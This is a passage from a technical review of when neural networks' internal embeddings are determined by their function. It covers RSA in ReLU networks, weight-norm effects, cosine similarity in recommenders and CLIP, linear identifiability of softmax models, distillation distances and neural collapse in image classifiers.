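| (−1, −1) | no | (0, 1.41) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | yes | (1.41, 2.83) | (1.41, 0) |
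| (1, −1) | yes | (0, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
| (1, 1) | no | (0, 1.41) | (2.83, 1.41) |

The RSA score between the two networks is −0.03. If we add a third unit, which computes 3 ReLU(v + √2), to the difference network and set the unit's readout weight to zero, the network's output stays the same for every input. But its similarity matrix now has a correlation of 0.99 with the sum network's matrix and only 0.08 with its own earlier one. RSA would pair it with a network that computes a different function. An intervention would reveal the problem, because changing the third unit's value never affects the output.

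Theiss and colleagues proved that, for a fixed function, the range of possible RSA scores against a given similarity matrix grows with every added unit until it reaches a limit, which is the same for all functions. When the inputs are high-dimensional, such as images, and their number is at most the input dimension plus one, the limit is usually the full range from −1 to 1. A wide enough network can then compute any function while scoring arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 against any similarity matrix, including one from a brain recording. For 100 images, 4,949 units beyond the minimum are enough.

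When the inputs are not independent in this way, a network cannot produce every similarity matrix. For example, if one input lies halfway between two others, no ReLU network can make the outer two more similar to each other than they are, on average, to the middle one.

These results weaken the explanation that different networks often have similar embeddings because hard tasks have fewer solutions than easy ones. Theiss and colleagues argue that people tend to use larger networks for harder tasks, and the extra units can make up for the reduction in possible solutions.

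### When small weights make the geometry unique

Minimising the sum of squared weights removes much of this freedom, as it does in linear networks. Useless units only add to the sum, so their weights go to zero. Among the ways to scale a unit without changing the function, the sum is smallest when the unit's incoming and readout weights have equal length. Theiss and colleagues showed that each essential feature then contributes to the similarity matrix in proportion to its weight in the network's function. Each of the six XOR solutions therefore has only one possible similarity matrix, however many units the network has.

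In this result, a feature is what a single ReLU unit computes. The hard feature in the previous section was a property of the input that a network might need many units to compute, so the result doesn't imply that two equally important properties will take up equal variance.

Even the smallest weights do not always settle the matter. Consider a tent-shaped function that rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. One way to compute it is

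ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

and another is the mirror image, with −x in place of x. Both can reach the same minimum weight norm. But the input x = 2 activates all three units of the first version and none of the mirror image, so their similarity matrices differ. With six or more units, a network can also mix the two versions in any proportion. Theiss and colleagues proved that the similarity matrix is unique if the weights of the essential features satisfy a condition of linear independence, which the XOR networks meet and the tent does not.

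Another problem with minimum representation norm is that the minimum may not exist in a ReLU network. If a unit is inactive on every input in the comparison, its incoming weights can grow without limit, and without increasing the representation norm, while its readout weight shrinks towards zero. Deeper networks may also allow changes across several layers, which this analysis does not cover.

### What ordinary training finds

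The most direct way to get a small norm is *weight decay*, a common penalty on the squared weights. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) analyses tensor networks, which compute by multiplying arrays of weights and include deep linear networks as a special case. In tensor networks, weights have the smallest norm for their function exactly when neighbouring layers are *balanced*, which for two layers means W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ. The paper proves that weight decay drives any imbalance to zero exponentially fast.

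Training can also favour some solutions without an explicit penalty, which researchers call *implicit regularisation*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the standard example. In a linear regression with many perfect solutions, gradient descent that starts from zero and takes very small steps finds the one with the smallest norm. This example has only one layer of weights, so it explains why training might find a small combined map, as in the least-squares class, but that is not enough to determine the embeddings.

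*From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) shows that two-layer linear networks that start balanced stay balanced when trained by gradient descent with very small steps. Weights that all start close to zero are nearly balanced, so they may end up close to the minimum norm. But Dominé and colleagues note that even when the starting weights are small, a difference in scale between the layers can still produce *lazy* learning, in which the embeddings barely move from their random starting values.

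The clearest test in nonlinear networks comes from *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026), which compares two ways of setting the initial weights for an artificial task with 32 examples. When the weights were balanced and extremely small, at a scale of about 10⁻³⁰, the final norm approached the theoretical minimum as the networks became wider. With the default initial weights in the popular PyTorch library, the final norm kept increasing with width. This suggests that standard practice can leave a network far from the minimum, at least without weight decay.

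Theory doesn't offer much more reassurance for large networks. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) reports that researchers have proved that small starting weights favour simple solutions in several restricted settings, such as matrix factorisation, but this is still a conjecture for deep networks in general. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), there is no reason to think that standard networks start out balanced.

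Small starting weights can keep a network trained with weight decay from reaching the solution with the smallest norm. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay Requires Both Large Overparametrization* (2025) describes a ReLU network whose active units all line up along a single direction early in training. The smallest-norm solution needs units pointing in more than one direction, and weight decay can't get the network there, so it ends up with a simple solution that has a larger norm.

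Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each weight change from a small random batch of examples, also favours some solutions over others. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) studied deep linear networks placed between fixed, invertible matrices. Almost all pairs of optimal solutions have mismatched embeddings, because of changes like Q. But SGD behaves roughly as if it were also minimising the average squared gradient. Under this condition, every hidden layer of every such network has the same similarity matrix up to scale, even if the networks differ in width and depth. The proof assumes that the errors left after training are unrelated to the input, and they acknowledge that the result fails otherwise.

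SGD and weight decay can each single out a geometry, but not the same one. SGD balances the sizes of the gradients in neighbouring layers, while weight decay balances the sizes of the weights, and a network usually can't do both. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), which first presented the SGD result, also proves that weight decay breaks the match between networks. Two networks that compute the same function could therefore get a low RSA score because one was trained with more weight decay. Other learning rules may favour different geometries from either of these.

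A researcher with access to the weights can remove some of this ambiguity before comparing two ReLU networks. They can delete units that don't affect the output, merge duplicates, and rescale the remaining units so that each unit's incoming and readout weights have equal length, all without changing the function. This isn't possible with a brain recording, because it contains the neurons' activity but not the weights that read it out.

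## Models that score by dot product: recommenders, classifiers and language models

Many models compute one vector for the input, store one vector for each possible output, and score each output by the dot product of the two. In classifiers and language models, the input's vector is the final embedding and the output vectors are the rows of the readout. A recommender system, which predicts what people will watch or buy, has a vector for each user and one for each item. Because no nonlinear step separates the two vectors being multiplied, any invertible matrix can transform the input vectors without changing the scores, as long as the output vectors change to compensate.

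People often also compare the output vectors with each other. A streaming service might call two films similar if their vectors have high cosine similarity, although training used only dot products between users and films.

### Stretching the items without changing the recommendations

Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. We can double the first coordinate of every film and halve the second, then compensate by halving the first coordinate of every user and doubling the second.

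| | Original | Films stretched along first axis | Films stretched along second axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film A | (1, 1) | (2, 0.5) | (0.5, 2) |
| Film B | (1, −1) | (2, −0.5) | (0.5, −2) |
| One user | (3, 1) | (1.5, 2) | (6, 0.5) |
| User's score for A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| User's score for B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cosine similarity of A and B | 0 | 0.88 | −0.88 |

All three models make the same predictions for every user, so no viewing data could give us a reason to prefer one of the three cosines. More extreme stretching can bring the cosine as close to 1 or −1 as you like.

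Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, worked out when training leaves this freedom. They studied *matrix factorisation*, a standard kind of recommender simple enough to solve exactly. The data are a table X that records which items each user chose, with a row for each user and a column for each item. Training adjusts two matrices A and B, each with one short row per item, to make XABᵀ close to X. The rows of B are the item vectors. A user's vector is the sum of the rows of A for the items the user has chosen.

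Training also adds a penalty, or *regulariser*, to discourage the model from memorising the table. Two versions are common, and λ sets the strength of the penalty in both:

penalty on the product: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

separate penalties: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

These quantities define least-squares and minimum-representation-norm solutions in two-layer linear networks, and they have the same effect here. The penalty on the product does not determine the stretch, while separate penalties allow only rotations and reflections, which don't affect cosines.

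The penalty that leaves the cosines undetermined may also produce the better recommender. Steck and colleagues cite experiments in which it predicted held-out choices more accurately. They also describe an extreme case in which the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items. One of the permitted stretches then gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0 without changing what the model recommends.

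Steck and colleagues also tested how much this matters with shorter vectors. They knew of no good measure of semantic similarity for real items, so they simulated data with known groups. In the simulation, 20,000 users chose among 1,000 items in five clusters, based on how much they liked each cluster and how popular each item was. The models had 50-dimensional vectors. The researchers plotted the item cosines for three reasonable stretches of the model with the product penalty, and for the unique solution of the model with separate penalties. The four plots looked very different, although three of them came from the same recommender. The researchers compared the plots only by eye and left open whether the unique solution gives the best similarities.

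One of their remedies is to compare users by their rows in the predicted table XABᵀ, which no stretch can change. Steck and colleagues analyze only linear models, but they expect deep models to have similar or worse problems because different layers often have different penalties. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) extends the warning from stretches to every invertible linear change of coordinates.

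### Training on vectors of length one

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the fault lies with the training and not with cosine similarity. If training requires every vector to have length 1, stretching is no longer free, because it changes the lengths. For such vectors, cosine similarity also agrees with ordinary distance:

‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2 cos(x, y)

so both give the same nearest neighbours. Rescaling the vectors after training doesn't help. In the table above, it would leave the three cosines at 0, 0.88 and −0.88.

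The advice is sound in most cases, but the proof has a gap. Bouhsine argues that if only the item vectors must have length 1, any stretch would change the length of at least one of them. But a gain along one axis can cancel a loss along another. Take the items (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which have length 1 and a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which also have length 1 but a cosine of 0.5. The user vectors can have any length, so they can compensate as before.

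Adding items rules out more of these changes. A third item at (1, 0) rules out this stretch, which would make the item's length 1.22. In d dimensions, it takes at least d(d + 1)/2 items to rule out every linear change except rotations and reflections, because each item supplies one equation and a symmetric d-by-d matrix has that many unknowns. For 50 dimensions this is 1,275 items, more than the 1,000 in the simulation. Requiring the 20,000 user vectors to have length 1 too would add 20,000 conditions, which should be more than enough.

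Many current models do normalise both vectors. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and their captions, turns each image and each text into a vector of length 1. Training raises the cosine between an image and its caption and lowers the cosine between mismatched pairs. People also use CLIP to compare images with each other, but researchers disagree about whether the cosines between images are reliable.

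*IsoCLIP* (2026) points out that CLIP's training objective never compares two different images, and argues that this makes CLIP measure similarity between images poorly. *Cross the Gap* (2025) reports that the problem shrinks when training also pulls together the vectors of two altered versions of the same image. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (Herzog and Wang, 2026) answers that the cosines between images and texts already determine those between images. If vectors have 512 numbers, an image's dot products with 512 sufficiently varied text vectors are enough to calculate the image's vector, and the cosine between any two images can then be calculated from their vectors.

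They also repeated a test that had seemed to show the problem, searching a set of cat and dog photographs for the right animal. CLIP scored 99.3 out of 100 when the query was a text, but only 87.1 when it was another photograph. Two versions of DINO, a model trained on images alone, scored even lower with photographs as queries (81.8 and 84.3), so the lack of image-to-image training can't explain CLIP's lower score. Herzog and Wang suggest that a photograph is a more ambiguous query, because it could match another in background or style as well as in the animal. If so, CLIP's image cosines are not arbitrary, but they may measure a different kind of similarity from the one a user has in mind.

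Comparing separately trained models offers another check on normalisation. In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) compared CLIP with two similar models, SigLIP and FLAVA. After subtracting each model's average vector, they could approximately map one model's image vectors onto another's with a rotation or reflection. The same map, fitted only to images, also worked for texts. The models therefore roughly agree on the cosines between centred vectors.

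### When equal probabilities determine the final embedding

Classifiers and language models usually don't force their output vectors to have length 1, so two models can have the same outputs even if one's embedding space is a stretched version of the other's. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that, under a condition called *diversity*, two models with the same outputs can't differ in more complicated ways, such as one placing a set of inputs along a straight line and the other along a curve.

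The final embedding h(x) has d dimensions, and each output y has a vector w_y. The softmax function turns the scores h(x) · w_y into the probabilities p(y | x). The model satisfies the diversity condition if its embeddings span all d dimensions and the differences w_y − w₀ do too, where w₀ is the vector of any output chosen as a reference. The second part requires at least d + 1 outputs.

Now suppose that a second model, with embeddings h′(x) and output vectors w′_y, also has d dimensions and assigns exactly the same probability to every output for every input. If the first model satisfies the diversity condition, there is a single invertible matrix A such that

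h(x) = A h′(x) for every input x

w_y − w₀ = (A⁻¹)ᵀ (w′_y − w′₀) for every output y

This property is called *linear identifiability*. The proof rests on the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs. The denominator of the softmax cancels, and taking the logarithm leaves a dot product:

log p(y | x) − log p(0 | x) = h(x) · (w_y − w₀)

The left-hand side is the same in both models because their probabilities are the same. Each output therefore gives a measurement of the embedding along one direction, and the two models agree on all of these measurements. In d dimensions, d independent measurements are enough to locate a point, so we can calculate the measurements from the second model's embedding and solve for the first model's embedding. Both steps are linear and the same for every input, so a single matrix maps the second model's embeddings to the first's. This matrix must be invertible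 because the first model's embeddings span the space.

The small classifier of cats, dogs and horses, with output vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), shows how this works. For one photograph, the log ratio is 4 for cat against horse and 3 for dog against horse. The differences between the output vectors are (2, 0) and (1, 1), so

2h₁ = 4 and h₁ + h₂ = 3

which gives the embedding (2, 1). If the classifier had only the cat and dog classes, the probabilities would show only that h₁ − h₂ = 1, and (7, 6) would fit them just as well.

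The theorem implies that if a linear probe finds a property in one of the two models, some linear probe finds it equally well in the other, because the matrix can be absorbed into the probe's weights. Parallel directions also stay parallel. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model in which the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". But the matrix can stretch the space, so distances, cosines, principal components and RSA scores may differ between the models.

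The theorem covers only the final embedding. The two networks can have entirely different architectures up to that point, and each network's hidden layers can still be changed in other ways without affecting its outputs.

Language models usually have more outputs than embedding dimensions. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has about 50,000 tokens, and the final embedding in its smallest version has 768 dimensions. Image classifiers often have fewer outputs than dimensions. Ten classes can determine at most nine dimensions, and a standard ResNet-50 has 2,048 dimensions but only 1,000 ImageNet classes. Even with enough outputs, some dimensions may be undetermined, because the output vectors could lie in a smaller subspace. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) therefore treats diversity as a condition on the model, not the data.

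Marconato and colleagues extended the theorem to models that fail this condition or have different numbers of dimensions. If two such models give equal probabilities, only the parts of their embeddings that affect the output must match, up to a linear change. For example, suppose the embedding has three dimensions but the differences between output vectors all lie in the plane of the first two. The third coordinate then has no effect on the probabilities, so it could be zero in one model and the square of the first coordinate in another. A linear probe would recover that square exactly from the second model but could fail on the first, although both models give the same probabilities.

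Roeder and colleagues also tested whether trained networks approach the theoretical result. They used *canonical correlation analysis*, which finds the linear combinations of each model's coordinates that correlate most strongly. The average of these correlations is 1 if an invertible matrix turns one set of embeddings into the other, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. In a simulated task with 18 classes and two-dimensional embeddings, the average approached 1 after about 4,000 training steps. In networks trained to match patches of CIFAR-10 images, it increased with the amount of data and network width.

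Roeder and colleagues then compared four sizes of GPT-2. Across models, the last hidden layers were much more strongly correlated than three earlier layers, as the theory suggests. However, the four models have embeddings of different sizes and don't give the same probabilities, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. The researchers also reduced the embeddings with PCA before comparing them, which can hide differences in low-variance directions.

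### Nearly equal probabilities with different embeddings

Separately trained models almost never have exactly equal probabilities. The usual measure of how far apart they are is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*,

Σ_y p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / p′(y | x)]

averaged over inputs. It is zero when the two models agree completely. Standard training for classifiers and language models also minimises a KL divergence, up to a constant, between the data and the model.

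Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence even when no matrix maps one model's embeddings close to the other's. Their construction rearranges the classes. In a simple version, a model sorts photographs into four classes, whose output vectors have length 10 and point north, south, east and west. Each photograph's embedding has length 1 and points the same way as its class's output vector. In the second model, dogs and trucks swap places, in both the output vectors and the photograph embeddings.

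| Class | Direction in model 1 | Direction in model 2 | Probability for a cat photo in model 1 | Probability for a cat photo in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | east | east | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Dog | north | west | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 |
| Truck | west | north | 0.000000002 | 0.00005 |
| Ship | south | south | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

The models differ only in which wrong answers they rate as more likely. KL divergence weights each output by its probability, so these differences between unlikely outputs add up to just 0.00045. But cats and trucks lie in opposite directions in the first model and at right angles in the second. A matrix sends opposite points to opposite points, so no matrix can turn the first model's embeddings into the second's. The mean canonical correlation is 0.5 and, with one photograph per class, the RSA score is −0.5.

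Making the output vectors longer shrinks the KL divergence further without moving any embedding. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, lengthening them from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001. Two classifiers can therefore both fit their training labels almost perfectly and have unrelated embeddings. The construction requires most outputs to be very improbable, which Nielsen and colleagues note is also common in language models, because often only a few tokens could plausibly come next.

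Similar rearrangements appeared in ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional final embeddings, in which each class formed a cluster. Trucks and cars were always neighbours, but trucks lay between cars and ships in one network and between cars and horses in another. These two networks had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between their embeddings was 0.55.

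This example is weaker evidence than the theorem because the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, which is not small. It shows that classifiers can perform equally well with different embeddings, but these two also assigned different probabilities. Fitting ten classes into two dimensions also forces them into some order around a circle, which a larger embedding would not do.

### Distances that count the unlikely answers

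To guarantee similar embeddings, a distance between models has to take improbable outputs seriously. Nielsen and colleagues constructed one from log probabilities, in which the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million is large. For each output y, let σ_y be the standard deviation of log p(y | x) − log p(0 | x) across inputs. The central part of their distance is

√Var[log p(y | x) / σ_y − log p′(y | x) / σ′_y]

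where the variance is also across inputs. They take the largest value over all outputs but one, together with a similar comparison that exchanges the roles of inputs and outputs. (Two further terms ensure that the distance is zero only for identical probabilities.) If the result is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the embeddings is at most 2dε, on a scale from 0 to 1 that ignores the linear changes allowed by the theorem.

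The guarantee is informative only if ε is below 1/(2d), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.00065 for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. The CIFAR-10 networks were 1.55 apart, so the guarantee is uninformative for them. The distance still detects the rearranged models. In the simulation, it stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell almost to zero.

Nielsen and colleagues also found that as network width increased, the distances between networks by this measure became smaller and less variable, and the embeddings became more similar. They trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, to classify points in a plane, and kept those with over 90% accuracy. They tested the effect of width only on these artificial tasks. The result is compatible with the finding of Theiss and colleagues that extra units allow a greater range of similarity matrices,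 because that finding concerns which hidden embeddings are possible for a given function. Nielsen and colleagues studied the embeddings that training found, in a final layer that always had two dimensions.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simpler distance also works. It subtracts each model's average score for an input from that model's scores, then averages the squared difference between the two models' scores over inputs. If this *logit distance* is small enough, the mean canonical correlation must be close to 1. The guarantee is weaker when the scores vary little in some direction, because the distance then has to be smaller.

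A small KL divergence limits the logit distance if no probability falls below τ, but the limit is too loose to be useful. The squared logit distance can be up to 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, which makes this factor at least 23 million.

The difference matters in *distillation*, where a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. Nielsen and colleagues trained teachers to recognise 33 kinds of bird and an attribute of each picture, such as crest colour. They trained some students to minimise the KL divergence from the teacher's bird probabilities, and others to match the teacher's scores.

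| Network | Accuracy on birds | Accuracy of a linear probe for the attribute | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute score differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared score differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The student trained on KL divergence recognised birds as well as its teacher, but a linear probe could recover almost nothing about the attributes from the student's embeddings. Guessing among the 33 possible attributes would give an accuracy of 0.03. So conclusions drawn from the teacher's embeddings could be false of the student.

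The theory may not explain the whole gap. The students trained on scores also had a smaller KL divergence from the teacher than those trained to minimise it, so part of their advantage may be that scores are easier to learn from. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet repeated the experiment with language models, which are more likely to meet the diversity condition. They also warn that a teacher's scores for very unlikely outputs may be mostly noise, which a student that matches them would copy.

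## Image classifiers whose final embeddings collapse to one point per class

Many different embeddings can produce the same outputs, but the usual way of training image classifiers often leads to one particular arrangement. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), Papyan, Han and Donoho trained 480 classifiers with three kinds of architecture on seven standard datasets. As they kept training long after the networks got almost every training image right, the final embeddings of each class's training images moved towards a single point, and the points for the different classes moved towards a highly symmetric arrangement. Papyan and colleagues called this *neural collapse*.

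### The four properties

Let μₖ be the average final embedding of the training images in class k, and let mₖ be μₖ minus the average of all K class means. Neural collapse has four properties, which networks approach as training continues.

| Property | What the network approaches |
|---|---|
| Variability collapse | Every training image in class k has the embedding μₖ |
| Simplex arrangement | The vectors mₖ have equal lengths, and every pair forms the same angle |
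| Self-duality | Row k of the readout is mₖ multiplied by a constant shared by all classes |
| Nearest class centre | The network picks the class whose μₖ is nearest to the embedding |

The size of the angle follows from the fact that the centred means add up to zero. If we scale them to length 1 and call the cosine between any two of them c, the squared length of their sum is

K + K(K − 1)c = 0, so c = −1/(K − 1)

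With three classes, the cosine is −1/2 and the points form an equilateral triangle. With four, they form a regular tetrahedron. With ten, the cosine is −1/9 and the angle is 96.4 degrees, the largest angle that can separate every pair of ten vectors. The arrangement needs at least K − 1 dimensions, so the ten-class networks with two-dimensional embeddings in the previous section could not form it.

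In a collapsed ten-class network, a training photograph of a cat might score 9 for "cat" and −1 for each of the other nine classes. (The other scores are equal because constants added to the scores cancel the effect of the average embedding.) The probability of "cat" is then 0.9996, and "dog" and "truck" are equally unlikely. The class means therefore contain no information about which classes look alike.

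To measure variability collapse, Papyan and colleagues used

trace(Σ_W Σ_B†) / K

where Σ_W is the covariance of the embeddings around their class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, and † marks a pseudo-inverse. The measure falls towards zero as the clusters shrink relative to the distances between them. Papyan and colleagues also proved that the first two properties imply the other two, provided that the readout is optimal for the embeddings it receives.

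### Why the training objective favours this arrangement

Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, proposed a simple model of the phenomenon. A large network can produce almost any embedding for each training image, so their *unconstrained-features model* leaves out the earlier layers and optimises the embeddings directly, together with the readout. In the version that Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, analysed, training minimises

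average of −log p(correct class) + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖²

plus a penalty on the constants added to the scores. The columns of H are the embeddings of the training images. The two penalties have the same form as the quantity that defines minimum-representation-norm solutions in linear networks, where it fixes the similarity matrix.

Suppose first that the readout stays fixed. Finding the best embedding for a cat photograph means finding a short vector that gives "cat" a high probability. This problem doesn't depend on the photograph itself, so it is the same for every cat photograph. The penalty makes the problem strictly convex, so it has only one solution, and all cat photographs get the same embedding.

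A small example shows why the classes spread out evenly. It has three classes in a plane, and each class's embedding equals its readout row, with length 2. If the vectors are 120 degrees apart, the correct score exceeds each of the others by 6, and the average loss is 0.0049. If two of them are instead 90 degrees apart, with the third at 135 degrees from both, the average loss rises to 0.0135, although the lengths are the same. The closest wrong class contributes most of the loss, so moving two classes together raises the loss more than moving the third away lowers it.

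Zhu and colleagues proved that every global minimum has the collapsed form if the classes are equally large and the embedding has at least K dimensions. With more than K dimensions, there are no other local minima in which gradient descent could get stuck. The solutions differ only by rotations and reflections, so it should be unnecessary to train the readout. When they fixed it as a simplex from the start, their networks were as accurate as usual. Fixing the readout of a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes leaves 8% fewer weights to train.

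### When real networks depart from the model

The model contains neither images nor an architecture. It also penalises the size of the embeddings, whereas weight decay normally penalises the weights of the earlier layers. The choice of penalty seems to matter little. Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each one, and the embeddings collapsed both times, with test accuracies of 77.9% and 78.4%.

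Alqithami (2026), in *CÆNL*, summarises work by Súkeník and colleagues, who found that when the model has several layers, solutions with fewer dimensions can beat the collapsed one. However, they proved that for certain ResNets and transformers with weight penalties, the best solution approaches collapse as depth increases. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) note in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* that when some classes have far fewer images than others, the readout rows of the rare classes can merge. Networks that learn modular addition, the subject of the next section, are another exception to the predicted pattern.

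Even with balanced classes, collapse can take a long time. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) trained a network with the usual softmax loss for 600 epochs (passes through the data). It classified every training image correctly from epoch 10, but the variance within classes never fell below 7.6% of the variance between them. Rupa set the threshold for collapse at 1%, which networks reached after a switch to squared error. Too much weight decay prevented collapse. Rupa also cites a proof by Zhao and colleagues that the weight decay in AdamW, a common optimizer, prevents it.

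Researchers also disagree about how common collapse is. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (2024) argues that neither deep networks nor the brain area that recognises objects shows collapse. Some of this disagreement may come from differences in how long the networks were trained and whether researchers looked at training images or new ones.

### What the collapsed layer reveals

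In a collapsed network, the final embedding of a training image reveals the predicted class, which is the one with the nearest mean. The embeddings also nearly reveal the readout, because its rows are proportional to the centred class means. On the four-point square, by contrast, the embeddings were compatible with readouts that gave different answers. The readout can be inferred here only because training has aligned it with the class means, and a later change to the network could destroy that alignment without affecting any output.

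After we subtract each network's average embedding, two fully collapsed networks trained on the same labels have the same similarity matrix for the training images, up to scale, so their RSA score is 1 whatever their architectures. Swapping dogs and trucks, which could make embeddings unrelated in the previous section, only reflects the simplex here. But this perfect score shows only that the networks have learned the same labels.

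Collapse doesn't show how a network learned its classes. Zhu and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one, so a photograph's content couldn't help to predict its class. Networks that were wide enough memorised the labels, and their final embeddings still collapsed. A network that recognises animals and vehicles can therefore have the same arrangement of final embeddings, on its own training data, as one that has memorised 50,000 random labels, although the steps that lead to those embeddings must be very different.

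Earlier layers may preserve more of the differences between images of the same class. In a preliminary experiment with handwritten digits, the last hidden layer collapsed first and most, and the first hidden layer collapsed least (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022, *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*).

### Fine structure within a class

Collapse is never complete in practice, and the small differences that remain within each class can contain a lot of information. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as "airplane or dog" and "cat or ship". They trained a ResNet-18 on these five labels until its embeddings formed five tight clusters in the predicted arrangement.

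They then used t-SNE and an automatic clustering method to split each cluster into two groups, and trained a linear classifier on the embeddings to tell the ten groups apart. After they matched the groups to the original classes in the most favourable way, the classifier was over 93% accurate on new images, about as good as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. If the paired classes had shared a single point, no classifier could have exceeded 50%. The accuracy on the original labels also shows that the groups were real and not artefacts of t-SNE, which can exaggerate clusters.

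The structure was still visible after 1,000 epochs and reflected how similar the images were. When Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 with its 100 classes merged into 20 natural groups, bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed but were separate from buses and trains. Crabs and lobsters were also mixed. When they merged the classes at random instead, the classes separated much better.

The data seem to shape the embeddings early in training, and the labels later. With five labels, the ten original classes formed clusters first, and the labels then pulled those clusters together. With 20 labels, made by randomly splitting each class in two, the embeddings again moved towards ten clusters first. This suggests that the five-label network learned to recognise dogs and airplanes separately before giving them the same label. Like any probe, the linear classifier can't confirm this. The effect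 depends on the architecture. Yang and colleagues found it in ResNets and DenseNets but not in VGG, an older convolutional design.

*Topological Neural Collapse* (Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, 2026) examined what remains in another way, by calculating the correlations between every pair of units in the last hidden layer for each class. The differences between classes in these correlations were very uneven and grew late in training, whereas one might expect them to be equal if the classes differed only in their positions on a simplex. One reason for the unevenness is that 24% to 56% of the units were completely inactive for an average class, though most of these were active for some other class. The differences were still uneven after a correction for such units.

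The correlations also became less reproducible. When Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto split a class into two random halves, the difference between the halves' correlations grew to between 14 and 242 times its initial value. Correlations don't depend on the size of the variation, so they can magnify differences that are almost too small to affect the output. Some of the variation that remains in a collapsed class may therefore be noise, unlike the subclasses that Yang and colleagues recovered.

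### Collapse and generalisation

Papyan and colleagues saw collapse as beneficial, partly because test accuracy usually improved while it was happening. Accuracy rose in 18 of their 21 combinations of dataset and architecture between when the network first fitted its training data and the end of training. But the median gain was only 0.35 percentage points, and the DenseNet's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 65.0% to 62.4%.

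Other results suggest that the link between collapse and generalisation is weak. Zhu and colleagues trained the same architecture with three optimizers, all of which produced collapse, but the networks differed noticeably in test accuracy. Mixon and colleagues had already noted that collapse helps a classifier generalise if the step from image to embedding generalises, which collapse on the training images can't guarantee. Hong and Ling, whose work Alqithami summarises, went beyond the unconstrained-features model by including the data. They showed that shallow ReLU networks can collapse and still generalise poorly when the signal in the data is weak.

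Hui and colleagues argue that researchers should measure collapse separately on training images and new images. In their experiments on five datasets, the embeddings of new images never collapsed, even when the embeddings of training images did. With more training data, the new images formed tighter clusters, but the training images formed looser ones when training stopped. Collapse isn't necessary for good performance, since a network that sees each example at most once can generalise well without fitting its training set closely.

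Strong collapse may be harmful if the network later has to learn something else. Hui and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to separate animals from objects, saved it at several stages, and trained each saved copy to distinguish the eight original classes. The more collapsed copies did worse. They had also trained for longer, so this experiment alone can't isolate the effect of collapse. But Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite work in which Harun and colleagues controlled the degree of collapse directly and found that stronger collapse hurt generalisation to unfamiliar data.

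### Networks that predict numbers

A regression network predicts numbers instead of classes, so its training examples don't fall into K groups. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues found a related pattern in networks that predict robot movements, driving controls or a person's age (*The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, 2024). If the network predicts n numbers, its final embeddings collapse to an n-dimensional subspace, which the rows of the readout also span. This subspace is a line for a network that predicts age and a plane for one that predicts a car's speed and steering angle.

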